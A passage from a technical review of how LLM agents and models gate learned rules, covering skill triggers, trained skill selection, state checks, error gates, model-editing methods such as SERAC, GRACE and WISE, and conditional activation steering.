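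He and colleagues check only whether new action-pattern triggers fire too rarely, because a skill that never fires wastes the testing budget. The pattern must match at least once in half of the stored episodes, or the system sends the whole proposal back for rewriting. But a rule like the pin, which might matter in one session out of a hundred, would fail the check or pass only with a pattern broad enough to fire almost everywhere.

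Conditional triggers kept the prompt short. With general triggers, the prompt grew during training to 1.29 times its length in training without skills. But bad skills still did harm under conditional triggers. A small Qwen model solved 75.3% of ALFWorld tasks when trained without skills, 89.8% when the system tested skills before adopting them, and only 62.7% when the system adopted every proposed skill untested. He and colleagues also saw models apply loaded skills where the skills didn't fit.

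### Similarity with written exclusions

A lookup needs codes, but most requests are ordinary sentences, so many agents compare the request with a description of each skill. A description that says only what the skill is for doesn't specify which requests to exclude. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) uses a language model to add these exclusions. A program then extracts the phrases that say when to use the skill and converts them into embeddings, which define an activation region. It does the same with the phrases that say when not to use the skill to define an exclusion region.

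Negation is awkward for this method. "Do not use for chart images without spreadsheets" shares most of its words with requests that the skill should accept, so a plain embedding may place the exclusion inside the activation region. To pull them apart, Gautam and colleagues blend the embedding of each phrase with that of the sentence around it. They define the distance between two phrases as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and calculate three figures:

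- **Coverage breadth** is the average distance between positive phrases. A low value suggests a trigger that is too narrow.
- **Negative specificity** is the average distance from each negative phrase to the nearest positive one. A low value means that the exclusions barely exclude anything.
- **Boundary sharpness** is the smallest distance between any negative phrase and any positive one, which picks out the worst ambiguity.

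Human authors almost never wrote exclusions, and their descriptions averaged 0.006 for boundary sharpness, compared with 0.238 for the revised descriptions. Gautam and colleagues then matched 23 tasks against a pool of 190 skills. The right skill ranked first for 17 tasks (73.9%) with the revised descriptions and 13 (56.5%) with the human ones. The system could see each skill's own task when revising it, so some of the improvement may come from wording borrowed from the task.

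A second test shows that a better description can make little difference to the outcome. An Excel agent saw a list of skill names and descriptions and could load any skill in full. One of the skill libraries had been built partly by using the activation and exclusion regions to decide whether a training task called for a new skill, a revision or no change. During the test, however, the agent itself chose which skills to load.

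| Library | Tasks passed (of 50) | Requests where the agent loaded a skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| 69 unrevised skills | 52% | 20.0% |
| 22 revised skills | 52% | 35.8% |

The agent loaded revised skills nearly twice as often as unrevised ones, but it passed and failed exactly the same tasks with both libraries. The unrevised library raised the number of passes by 18, although at a 20% loading rate, the agent would have loaded a skill on only about ten of the 50 tasks. If that rate held on these tasks, at least eight of the gains came without the agent loading a skill. The list of descriptions may have helped by itself, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

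Exclusions work when the user states the relevant difference in the request. Suppose the user of the first repository says "Try this project with version 3 of the library." The pin closely matches this request, but following it would do the opposite of what the user wants. An exclusion such as "not when the user asks to test an upgrade" would withhold the pin here. But if the user says only "Set up this project", no exclusion can separate the two repositories.

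### Training the agent to skip a skill

When the agent makes the choice, training can improve its judgement. *Skill or Skip?* first measures the room for improvement, using 513 pairs of runs on the same tasks, with and without access to skills. Skills turned a failure into a success in 69 pairs, turned a success into a failure in 43, and had no clear effect in the other 401.

Harmful skill calls looked about as relevant as helpful ones. The average embedding similarity between the task and the chosen skill was 0.719 where the skill did harm and 0.721 where it helped, so a stricter similarity threshold would remove both kinds of call about equally.

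In one harmful case, the user wanted to buy 100 Apple shares at a limit price of $150. Without skills, the agent placed the order, then looked it up and cancelled it as asked. With skills available, it called one for placing stock orders, which led it to look up the live price of $227.16. It used that price in the order, and the purchase failed for lack of funds. Later it tried to cancel an old order that had already gone through. The skill matched the task, and its instructions included keeping a limit price set by the user.

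The training method, SelSkill, creates examples of the choice itself. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent works on a task while the system records how uncertain the model is about its next words.
2. At some of the most uncertain points, the system copies the run so far and continues it in two ways, one with the skill and one without.
3. Both copies run to the end. The system prefers a success to a failure, and the shorter run if both succeed. If both fail, it discards the pair.
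4. Training makes the preferred continuation more likely, using only the agent's first three turns after the fork.

The system also trains on whole runs, preferring those that succeeded. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave these results on ALFWorld:

| | Tasks solved | Skill calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 78.9% | 0 |
| Skills available, no training in when to use them | 75.8% | 2.55 |
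| Prompt that discourages unnecessary calls | 71.9% | 1.41 |
| Separate classifier trained to decide use or skip | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| SelSkill, after three rounds | 86.7% | 0.44 |

Telling the model to be careful didn't work. With the classifier, the agent made almost as few skill calls as with SelSkill but solved fewer tasks, so fewer calls alone can't explain SelSkill's result. Better gating may not explain all of it, because training on whole successful runs can also improve the agent's ordinary actions. On BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions, the trained model used skills more often than before (1.01 calls per task, up from 0.73) and solved more tasks (24.2%, compared with 18.5%).

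The researchers also added irrelevant skills to the list for BFCL:

| Skills in the list | Tasks solved | Calls to irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (none irrelevant) | 24.2% | – |
| 28 | 24.2% | 0 of 301 |
| 38 | 25.4% | 5 of 250 |
| 68 | 21.4% | 0 of 263 |

The added skills almost never misled the model, but they came from unrelated subjects such as music streaming and fitness tracking, so none was a near miss. The table shows that the model can ignore a fitness skill when trading shares, which is much easier than recognising that a skill for stock orders will do harm in a particular case.

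SelSkill's labels depend only on whether the task succeeds and how many steps it takes, so they miss problems that appear later. If version 2 installs in the second repository and the tests pass, the training gets no signal that the pin was a mistake, even if a feature breaks a month later. The method also trains on a fixed set of skills, whereas an agent that learns rules from experience may add new ones at any time. Some of the judgement carries over to unfamiliar skills, but the gain is small. Success on Tau-bench, which simulates customer service, rose from 39.6% to 41.4% without further training.

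### Checking the current state

In another failure from *Skill or Skip?*, the agent called the right skill too early. It had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp, but it called the skill before picking up the lamp. The simulator returned "Nothing happens", and the agent kept trying until it ran out of steps. A check on what the agent was holding would have prevented the first call.

Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, build such a check for ALFWorld. A small program reads each observation using fixed text patterns, without a language model, and records where the agent is, what it holds, which containers are open and where it last saw each object. They call this record a "belief state" because the agent can't see the whole house and the record may be wrong.

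Every stored memory carries the goal and state from the time when the agent made it. The system retrieves memories with a similar goal (task type, object and destination) and then compares the agent's hand then, h_m, with its hand now, h_t. A memory passes only if

(h_m is empty) ⇔ (h_t is empty).

This test is crude, since a memory made while the agent was holding a mug passes when it is holding an apple, and one made at the fridge passes at the sink. It would still have caught the early use of the lamp, provided the memory was made while the agent was holding the lamp.

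The system then checks the surviving memories against a manual of rules about the simulator. If a memory recommends an action that breaks a rule, the system vetoes the memory. If the action only might break a rule, the system adds a warning and lets the model decide. Warning instead of vetoing keeps more useful memories, but it also leaves the text of the flagged memories in the prompt, where it can still influence the agent.

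On 134 unfamiliar tasks, the full system raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 35.8% to 59.7%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 86.6% to 98.5%. The rule manual alone accounted for 14.9 of the Llama model's 23.9 percentage points of improvement. Adding memory accounted for the other 9.0, although ungrounded memory hurt performance on some types of task. Because the entire memory was either on or off in this comparison, the results can't show how much of the benefit came from the check on the agent's hand.

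The same idea works well for the pin. Before showing the note, a program can search the build script for `bundle` and look for the function in the newest release. This directly checks the fact that distinguishes the two repositories. It also stops the note from appearing once version 3.1 is out, without anyone editing it. But somebody has to write the check, and the agent has to run it each time.

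A check can also be inconclusive. If the build script assembles function names at run time, a search for `bundle` may find nothing even though the script calls it. A program that treats "not found" as "false" will then fail to activate the rule. Returning "unknown" is better, with a default chosen by comparing the harm of missing an activation with the harm of activating the rule needlessly.

Suppose the rule applies with probability p, a missed activation costs M, and a false activation costs F. Showing the rule has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and withholding it has an expected cost of pM. The gate should therefore show the rule when

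p > F / (F + M).

In an invented example, missing the pin wastes five minutes on a failed build, and applying it wrongly causes two hours of debugging. The gate should then show the pin only when p exceeds 120/125, or 96%. For the rule "back up the database before changing its structure", an unnecessary backup might take five minutes and a missing one might waste ten hours, so the threshold is 5/605, or about 0.8%. An "unknown" result should therefore hide the pin but activate the backup rule, and one similarity threshold for the whole store can't be right for both.

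### Trying without the rule first

Every gate described so far predicts whether a rule will help. With an *error gate*, the agent first attempts the task with no stored rule in its prompt and checks the result. It starts again with the rule only if that attempt failed.

This protects every task that the agent can already solve. For a given task, let y₀ be 1 if the agent succeeds without the rule and 0 if it fails, and let y₁ be the same for an attempt with the rule. An agent that always reads the rule gets y₁, so it loses any task with y₀ = 1 and y₁ = 0. With an error gate, the result is

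y = y₀ + (1 − y₀) · y₁.

If y₀ is 1, the second term is zero and y is 1 regardless of the rule, because the agent never reads it. If y₀ is 0, y equals y₁. So y is the larger of y₀ and y₁, and even a bad rule can't turn a success into a failure.

Across the 513 pairs of runs, making skills available gained 69 tasks and lost 43, a net gain of 26, or 5.1 percentage points. A perfect error gate would have kept all 69 gains and avoided the losses, for a gain of 13.5 points. The difference is greatest for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite on BFCL, where skills helped in 5 pairs and hurt in 16. The gate would have turned that net loss of 11 tasks into a gain of 5.

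This estimate is too generous, though, because the gated agent gets two attempts and the results of single runs are partly luck. Let s be the chance of success on the first attempt, and let r and r₀ be the chances that a retry succeeds after a failure, with and without the rule. The gate's overall success rate is s + (1 − s)r, while two attempts without the rule would give s + (1 − s)r₀. With s = 70%, r = 40% and r₀ = 50%, the gate reaches 82%, which looks like a 12-point gain, but retrying without the rule would have reached 85%. The rule therefore lowered the success rate by 3 points, entirely on tasks that the agent had failed once. A fair test of an error gate has to include a second attempt without the rule.

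The guarantee also depends on the check that decides whether the first attempt failed. If the check wrongly rejects good results at rate a, and a retry with the rule succeeds with probability q, the agent loses s · a · (1 − q) of all tasks. With s = 80%, a = 5% and q = 90%, this is 0.4%, which is tolerable. Wrongly accepting bad results may matter more. When the calendar service ignores the "attendees" field and reports success, a check that relies on error messages will accept the result, and the agent will never read the rule that could have fixed it.

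The guarantee also assumes that the agent can undo the first attempt. In ScienceWorld, some mistakes, such as focusing on the wrong object, bring an immediate score of −100. Yuan and colleagues give memories of these mistakes double weight so that the agent sees them in time. With an error gate, the agent would read the warning only after the penalty. Rules about actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting data, need a gate that opens before the agent acts.

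The pin suits this gate much better, as long as the agent can restore the project's files after a failed build. In the first repository, the agent tries the newest release, the build fails, and the note appears. In the unrelated repository, the build passes and the note stays out of the prompt. After version 3.1 comes out, the first repository's build passes too, so the note no longer appears there, even though nobody has noticed that it is stale. No other gate here does this unless somebody writes down what to check.

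The drawback is that a build fails every time the agent sets the project up, for as long as the function is missing. The agent should also match the error to the rule. If the second repository's build fails because the disk is full, a gate that responds to any failure will bring up the pin, which can't help and may misdirect the retry. Requiring `bundle` in the error message prevents this. The message then serves as an exact key, and the failed build already produces it, so the agent needs no extra step to get it.

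### Choosing a gate by the cause of the harm

These failures have different causes, so a gate that prevents one may not prevent another. When a rule is about the wrong subject, filtering by similarity or letting the model choose is usually enough to exclude it. In the tests with irrelevant skills, the trained model called one only 5 times in 814. When the subject is right but one condition differs, as in the majority-vote trap, the gate has to test that condition with an exact key or a state check.

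A state check also helps prevent the agent from applying the right rule at the wrong moment, as with the lamp. It is less effective at blocking help the agent doesn't need. In one run from *Skill or Skip?*, the agent only had to put a tomato in the microwave, but it also called a skill for heating it. The agent was holding the tomato, so checking what it held would not have blocked the skill. It could have avoided the extra step by comparing the skill with the goal, learning to skip the skill, or trying the task without skills first.

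When the world has changed, the rule needs a check that reads live information, or an error gate. When the model doesn't follow a correct rule in its prompt, as happened with `salesforce-backup`, a program has to apply or enforce the rule, because no gate on the text can help.

Developers can also combine gates, starting with the one that takes the least work. For the pin, opening the list of dependencies could trigger a search for `bundle` and a check of the newest release. If both confirm the condition, the agent sees the note. If either returns "unknown", the agent tries building with the newest release and sees the note only if the build fails with an error about `bundle`. The agent therefore risks a failed build only when the direct checks are inconclusive.

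| Gate | For | Against | The pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact key | Never confuses partly matching situations; a program can apply the answer | Needs fields that somebody chose in advance; misses unfamiliar keys | Separates the repositories if the key records whether the build calls `bundle`; goes stale unless it also records what the newest release lacks |
| Fixed trigger | Cheap and predictable; delivers the rule at the right moment | Sees one event and not the rule's scope | Fires in both repositories when the agent opens the list of dependencies |
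| Similarity with exclusions | Works on ordinary sentences; needs no codes | Can't use facts missing from the request | Can stay silent when the user asks to test version 3; can't separate two requests to "set up this project" |
| Trained choice | Can learn when a relevant skill doesn't help | Costs training; sees only harm that shows up in the task's result | May apply the pin in the second repository if version 2 passes the tests there |
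| State check | Reads the deciding fact before the agent acts | Somebody must write the check; the answer may be wrong or unknown | Separates the repositories and falls silent after version 3.1 |
| Error gate | Can't harm a task that the agent solves without the rule, if the check is sound and the attempt reversible | Costs a failed attempt; misses silent failures; unfit for irreversible acts | Right in both repositories and after version 3.1, at the price of a failed build each time the pin is needed |

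## Switching a behaviour on by condition beside a frozen model

A text gate can only let a rule into the prompt or keep it out. Once the rule is in, the model may give it too much or too little weight. A rule in a module store acts directly on the model's computation, and while its gate is shut, that computation is exactly the same as it would be without the module.

Most research on such modules comes from model editing, which corrects single facts in a trained model. An edit pairs a question with a new answer, such as "Who is the UK prime minister?" with "Boris Johnson", so it is a learned rule with a very simple action. Researchers usually score an editor on *edit success* (whether the model gives the new answer to the original question), *generalization* (whether it also does so for paraphrases) and *locality* (whether its answers to other questions stay the same). Missed activations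 show up as low generalization and false activations as low locality.

### Letting a second model answer

SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, set the pattern for later editors. It keeps the edits as text and adds two small trained networks. The scope classifier reads a stored edit and a new input, and estimates the probability that the edit applies. The counterfactual model reads the same pair and writes the answer that would be right if the edit were true. When an input arrives:

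1. The classifier scores it against every stored edit.
2. SERAC picks the edit with the highest score.
3. If that score is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model answers, using the input and the edit. Otherwise the frozen model answers and never sees the edit.

The classifier learns from pairs of an edit and a question, where the question is either inside or outside the edit's scope. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately included hard cases of both kinds. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is inside the scope of the edit above, although it turns the question around. An edit about the ship type of the USS Lawrence should not change the answer about the USS Sumner, although the two questions are almost identical.

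SERAC outperformed earlier editors in 2022, but it has done worse in later tests. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model using CounterFact, a benchmark of invented changes to facts. With SERAC, the model gave the new answer to 99.2% of the original questions and 65.1% of the paraphrases, but only 37.2% of its answers to similar-looking questions stayed the same. A simplified version called Defer did even worse in other comparisons, though it did not have the additional training examples that SERAC depends on.

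### A radius around each edit

GRACE uses a distance instead of a classifier to decide when an edit applies. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, the hidden state, into another. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model read the edited question. The value is a replacement for the layer's output, trained until the model gives the new answer. For each new input, GRACE finds the key nearest to the hidden state entering the layer. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as usual.

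The radius therefore does the job of a written condition. Suppose an edit tells the model that the first repository uses version 2 of the library. The distances from its key might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Distance from the key | Should the edit fire? |
|---|---|---|
| The original question about the first repository | 0 | Yes |
| The same question, lightly reworded | 2 | Yes |
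| The same question, heavily reworded | 4 | Yes |
| The original wording, but about the second repository | 5 | No |
| How to boil an egg | 12 | No |

A radius of 6 is too wide, because the edit also fires for the second repository. A radius of 1 is too narrow, because the edit misses both rewordings. A radius of 4.5 gives the right result for all five questions.

Suppose the default radius is 4.5 and somebody adds an edit saying that the second repository uses version 3. The two keys are 5 apart, less than the sum of their radii, and their answers differ, so GRACE sets both radii to half the distance, 2.5. The heavily reworded question, at distance 4, no longer activates the first edit. If a third repository with yet another version then gets a key at distance 3 from the first one, the first radius shrinks to 1.5, and the lightly reworded question no longer activates the first edit either.

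Two default radii conflict only when their keys are less than 9 apart, so half the distance between the keys is always below 4.5. As more edits with different answers fall in the same region, their radii shrink, even though the first repository has not changed.

An edit with the same answer instead enlarges the radius, because GRACE adds the default radius to the existing one. If the heavily reworded question is entered as a correction, the first edit's radius grows from 1.5 to 6, and that edit may now fire for a fourth repository at distance 5.5. The radius therefore depends as much on which corrections arrive, and in what order, as on the rule's scope.

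In the original tests, GRACE made 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model using only 137 keys. The model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the edited questions, and its score on its original task fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tested GRACE on the larger Llama-2 using zsRE, a set of factual questions with paraphrases. GRACE handled 36% of paraphrases after a single edit and 8% after 1,000. Shrinking radii would be expected to cause this drop, but they can't explain the 36%, because a single edit has no neighbours. Either the starting radius was too small or the hidden states of paraphrases lay too far apart.

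### When shared words outweigh meaning

The invented example was easy for GRACE because every paraphrase lay closer to the key than the question about the second repository did. Rizwan and colleagues show that real hidden states often do not follow this order. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can lie closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Prompts that share words end up close together even when they mean different things, an effect Rizwan and colleagues call *lexical bias*.

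No radius can fix this. If the question about the second repository were at distance 3 and the heavily reworded question at distance 4, any radius that included the reworded question would also include the other one. In a test on 500 CounterFact cases, the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases for T5-small, 10% for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama-2. These figures come from an early layer, chosen because the bias is weaker there.

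Their remedy, PENME, inserts a small network that maps each hidden state to a new position before GRACE-style matching begins. Training uses pairs of prompts at distance d after the mapping, with these penalties:

- for an edit and its paraphrase, ½d²
- for an edit and an irrelevant prompt, or two unrelated edits, ½ max(0, m − d)²

The first penalty pulls paraphrases towards the edit. The second pushes other prompts away until they are at least a margin m from the edit. Each edit's radius is the distance to its farthest training paraphrase plus a fixed allowance.

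After this training, the irrelevant prompt was closer in only 6.4% of cases for T5-small, 2.8% for GPT2-XL and none for Llama-2. In the test with 2,000 edits, Llama-2 with PENME gave the new answer to 90.6% of paraphrases and kept 86.9% of its answers to irrelevant prompts. With GRACE, the figures were 0.2% and 99.7%.

In Llama-2, 13% of irrelevant prompts still went wrong in the second test, although none had been closer to the edit than a paraphrase in the first. The first test compared distances to a single edit, whereas the second had thousands of radii of different sizes. Rizwan and colleagues point out that a prompt can fall inside the wide radius of some other edit. In a shared store, a wide gate for one rule can therefore cause false activations in situations that resemble another rule's.

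Training the mapping also requires paraphrases and near-miss cases. An agent might not have to collect them for every new rule, because some of the training carries over. When the researchers trained the network on 2,000 other CounterFact edits and then froze it, Llama-2 still handled 81.8% of paraphrases with 87.1% locality. On zsRE, a different dataset, locality was 71.6%, compared with 98.7% when the network had trained on the edits themselves.

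### One copied layer for every edit

WISE stores edits as weights, but in a copy of part of one layer, so the original stays intact. Wang and colleagues call the copy a "side memory". To decide which version to use, WISE calculates how much the layer's output would change if the copy replaced the original:

Δ(x) = ‖a(x) · (W′ − W)‖

Here a(x) is the signal entering that part of the layer, W is the original weights and W′ is the edited copy. Training makes Δ large for edited questions and small for irrelevant text. WISE records the smallest Δ among its edits and uses the copy whenever a new input's Δ exceeds that value.

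On Llama-2 and zsRE, the two designs failed in different ways:

| Editor | Edits | Edit success | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1 | 99% | 36% | 100% |
| GRACE | 1,000 | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| WISE | 1,000 | 77% | 72% | 100% |

GRACE retains nearly every edit but applies them to few paraphrases. WISE applies an edit to a paraphrase almost as often as to the original question, but it loses edits as they interfere with one another in the same weights. Without the part of its router's training that separates edited from irrelevant inputs, locality after 1,000 edits fell to 72%, though edit success rose to 84%.

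The perfect locality scores come from an easy test, because the irrelevant zsRE questions share neither wording nor subject with the edits. Another concern is that all edits share one threshold. If most produce a Δ above 15 but one produces only 9, the threshold drops to 9 for all of them. Because the edits also share weights, a developer can switch off the whole copy but cannot easily remove a single edit.

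This family of methods has performed badly in tests with many more edits. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected 506,035 question-answer pairs from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They found that editing techniques transferred poorly to this scale, and that retrieving stored text, or fine-tuning and then merging models, could work better. An agent with a few hundred rules needs far fewer edits, though its rules may be harder to tell apart.

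### A row for each edit

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) describes INLAY, which again stores edits as separate entries and changes as little of the computation as possible. Each edit is a row in a table, with a key, the words of the answer and some record-keeping data. The key is an embedding of the question from a separate sentence encoder. Adding a row takes about 5 to 15 milliseconds and requires no training.

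The gate looks up the closest row and applies up to three checks. The match must be close enough, it must beat the runner-up by some margin, and the input must ask about the same relation as the edit, as well as the same subject. If the input passes, INLAY intervenes at the very end of the computation. A language model gives every token a score and, in the simplest setting, writes the one with the highest score. INLAY adds a bonus b to the score of the next token in the stored answer:

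z′(next stored token) = z(next stored token) + b

When the gate opens, INLAY adds a bonus to the stored token's score, large enough to make it the highest, and leaves all other scores unchanged. It repeats this until it has written the whole answer. If the gate stays shut, INLAY adds nothing, and the output is bit-for-bit identical to the unmodified model's. Deleting the row removes the edit completely.

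Singh compared INLAY with other editors on CounterFact and on RippleEdits, which tests whether the consequences of an edit follow while other facts about the same subject survive. ROME and AlphaEdit rewrite the model's weights. All scores are out of 100:

| Method | CounterFact, GPT-J | CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | RippleEdits, GPT-J | RippleEdits, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLAY | 89.3 | 89.4 | 22.5 | 28.7 |
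| WISE | 70.3 | 94.7 | 34.3 | 14.2 |
| ROME | 79.7 | 77.7 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | – | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| Retrieved text in the prompt | 54.6 | 52.6 | 39.6 | 43.8 |

INLAY performs worse than WISE on CounterFact with Qwen2.5 and on RippleEdits with GPT-J. Retrieved text outperforms every editor on RippleEdits. The CounterFact comparison is approximate because the number of edits ranged from 1,000 to 5,000.

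INLAY scored well on CounterFact paraphrases, but its locality was only about 82 to 83%, compared with nearly 100% for WISE. Its output is guaranteed to be identical to the frozen model's only when the gate stays shut, and on neighbouring questions the gate opened wrongly about one time in six.

Questions about the same subject are harder for INLAY's gate, which fired wrongly on 97% of them in a separate test, or 67% with the relation check switched on. Singh then found that a bug had disabled this check in the published RippleEdits runs, but fixing it raised the scores by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. Raising the required margin over the runner-up from 0 to 0.15 helped more, improving locality from 57% to 100% in a test with 400 edits to GPT-2-XL.

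Retrieved text has an advantage over INLAY on RippleEdits because the model can reason from a sentence in its prompt, while INLAY can only return the stored answer. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in GRACE. After an edit that changes the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

Singh also reports 0% edit success for GRACE on CounterFact with three different models. This is hard to believe, since an edited question has a distance of zero from its own key. Wang and colleagues measured 93% or more on zsRE, and Rizwan and colleagues measured 100% on CounterFact. A fault in how Singh ran GRACE seems more likely than a failure of the method. Singh also finds, more broadly, that current editing benchmarks give an editor little credit for staying inactive, which is another reason to read high scores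 with care.

### Steering a kind of behaviour

Editing ties an answer to a question. *Activation steering* instead pushes the model towards a general behaviour, such as refusing a request, by adding a vector to its hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v is the behaviour vector and α sets the strength. On its own this has no gate, so a refusal vector makes the model refuse nearly everything. Conditional activation steering, or CAST, adds one. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, build it as follows:

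1. They collect two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the hidden states that each set produces.
2. At each layer, they find the direction that best separates the two sets. This is the condition vector c.
3. They obtain the behaviour vector v in the same way, from examples of refusing and complying.
4. A search over the training prompts picks the layer at which to check the condition, the threshold, and whether the gate should open above or below it.
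5. When a new prompt arrives, CAST measures how well its hidden state aligns with c. If the result is on the right side of the threshold, CAST adds v at the chosen layers for every token of the response.

The alignment is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c. For example, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. A gate that opens above 0.5 would open here. This example leaves out the squashing function that Lee and colleagues apply to the projection. The search in step 4 is necessary because useful thresholds differ between models. They were between 0 and 0.1 for one model and between 0.4 and 0.6 for another, so a developer can't move a CAST rule to a new model without fitting it again.

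For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate made this difference:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal vector always on | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| CAST | 83.3% | 2.4% |

The gate removed almost all false refusals but also some correct ones. The other six models gave similar results, refusing between 1.8% and 6.8% of harmless requests with CAST. But the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. A request for advice on preventing suicide would test the gate much better, because it shares its subject with requests that the model should refuse.

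Lee and colleagues also combined conditions ("if hate speech or legal advice, refuse") and reversed them ("if not legal advice, refuse"). Reversed conditions worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. They link this to how different a category is in meaning from the others, so CAST also has trouble when different situations look alike.

CAST checks the condition only during the first pass over the prompt and, if the condition is met, steers the whole response. If the model drifts to another subject partway through, steering does not switch on or off. An agent that starts a new response after every tool call gets a new check each time, but its prompt still contains the earlier parts of the session, which may keep steering on for too long.

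### Gating each step and each neuron

Newer methods make this decision at every token. DSAS, for example, uses a small trained detector to scale the steering up or down as the text develops. The steering can therefore respond when the subject changes, but it is fully off only when the scale reaches zero.

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a second choice, namely which parts of the hidden state to change. Their update is

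h′ = h + α · g(h) · (m ⊙ v)

The token-level gate g(h) is a single number that sets how strongly to steer at this step. The mask m has a 0 or a 1 for each neuron (each number in the hidden state), and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A neuron gets a 1 only if it passes two tests.

GAPS applies the *separability gate* once, in advance. It compares each neuron's values in examples with and without the unwanted behaviour and discards neurons whose values don't reliably distinguish the two. The *posterior gate* runs at every step and estimates which kind of example a remaining neuron's current value fits better. If a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in clean text, with equal spread, a value of 1.7 triggers steering and a value of 0.4 doesn't.

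The researchers tested this on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They tried a range of steering strengths and, for each method, reported the lowest toxicity that stayed within a fixed limit on lost ability. The share of toxic continuations from the Gemma-3 model was:

| Method | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% |
| DSAS | 3.52% |
| DSAS and separability gate | 2.06% |
| DSAS and posterior gate | 1.26% |
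| DSAS and both (GAPS) | 0.48% |

Most of the gain comes from the posterior gate. The combination isn't always best. With DSAS on Qwen-3, the posterior gate alone did better (1.86% against 2.32%).

GAPS still relies on the token-level gate to determine whether the behaviour belongs in the situation, so it doesn't solve the problem of scope. If the gate opens by mistake, the mask can limit the damage by not changing neurons that already look normal.

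The posterior gate also assumes that unwanted and wanted behaviour are equally likely beforehand, which Fereidouni and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose a neuron's value is twice as likely in toxic text as in clean text. If toxic and clean text are equally common, the probability of toxicity is 2/3, and GAPS steers. If only 1% of text is toxic, the probability is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.99), or about 2%, and steering is almost certainly a mistake. The token-level gate raises the odds by filtering out most clean text first, but a rule that rarely applies would still need a stricter setting.

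### From single facts to behavioural rules

Facts are an easy case for a gate because the prompt usually names the subject. This was also true in SERAC's early experiments with behaviour. The edit "Topic: bananas, Sentiment: negative" made a chatbot that had spoken positively about bananas speak negatively about them, and the gate only had to detect a question about bananas. The pin is harder because the user says "Set up this project", and whether the pin applies depends on a function call somewhere in the build script.

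A gate that reads hidden states has one advantage over comparing the request with the note. The hidden state depends on everything the model has read, so it may reflect the call to `bundle` once the agent has opened the build script. It is unclear whether a distance or a single direction could pick out that call among hundreds of lines. The editing tests don't settle this because they use short questions. Lexical bias is another reason for doubt, since two build scripts that differ in one call share nearly all their words.

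CAST comes closer to what a behavioural rule needs, because "a harmful request" is a kind of situation that can involve any subject. But its condition vector came from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. CAST's performance levels off quickly as examples are added, so far fewer may be enough, but an agent that has just broken a build has only one. It could have a language model invent more, but they would reflect the agent's guess about why the build broke, including any mistake in it.

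The actions differ as well. An edit supplies a short answer, and a steering vector supplies a tendency, such as refusing. "Install version 2, then run the build" requires a series of steps. INLAY could force the digit 2 into a configuration file, but the agent would still have to find the right file and keep the rest of the project consistent with it. SERAC's counterfactual model could in principle work out such steps, since it reads both the rule and the situation, but this would leave the agent's work to a small model.

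None of these gates checks the outside world, either. The release of version 3.1 doesn't change the hidden state until the agent reads about it. Somebody who notices the release can delete the row in INLAY or the codebook entry in GRACE, but neither module will prompt them to.

A more promising arrangement uses the module only as a gate and keeps the rule as text. Rizwan and colleagues tried this for longer answers. Because PENME's gate sits in an early layer, the system can stop there when an edit matches, add the edit to the prompt and start again. With Llama-2, the similarity of the answers to reference texts rose from 16.57 to 21.98. When no edit matches, the prompt stays the same and the model continues as normal.

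For the pin, a program that searches the build script for `bundle` is still simpler and more reliable than any of these modules. A learned gate makes more sense for conditions that nobody can write as a search, such as "the user is asking for legal advice" or "the customer is about to give up". In those cases, the agent could use the hidden state to retrieve the rule, then read the rule's written condition before applying the rule.

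## Training a rule into the weights and taking it out again

Fine-tuning has no built-in way to switch a rule off outside its scope, because it changes weights that the model uses for every input. A separate module added to a frozen model can be left inactive, so that the unmodified model handles those inputs.

One common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), shows why. It keeps each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to add to it. In the smallest version, called rank 1, the correction consists of two lists of numbers, u and v, and the layer turns an incoming hidden state x into

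Wx + (v · x)u

The number v · x sets how strongly the correction acts. If v is (1, 0), the strength is 2 for the hidden state (2, 1) and 0.3 for (0.3, 4). This number acts like a gate, but it has no threshold and is almost never exactly zero. A developer can detach a LoRA adapter, but an attached adapter acts on every input, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

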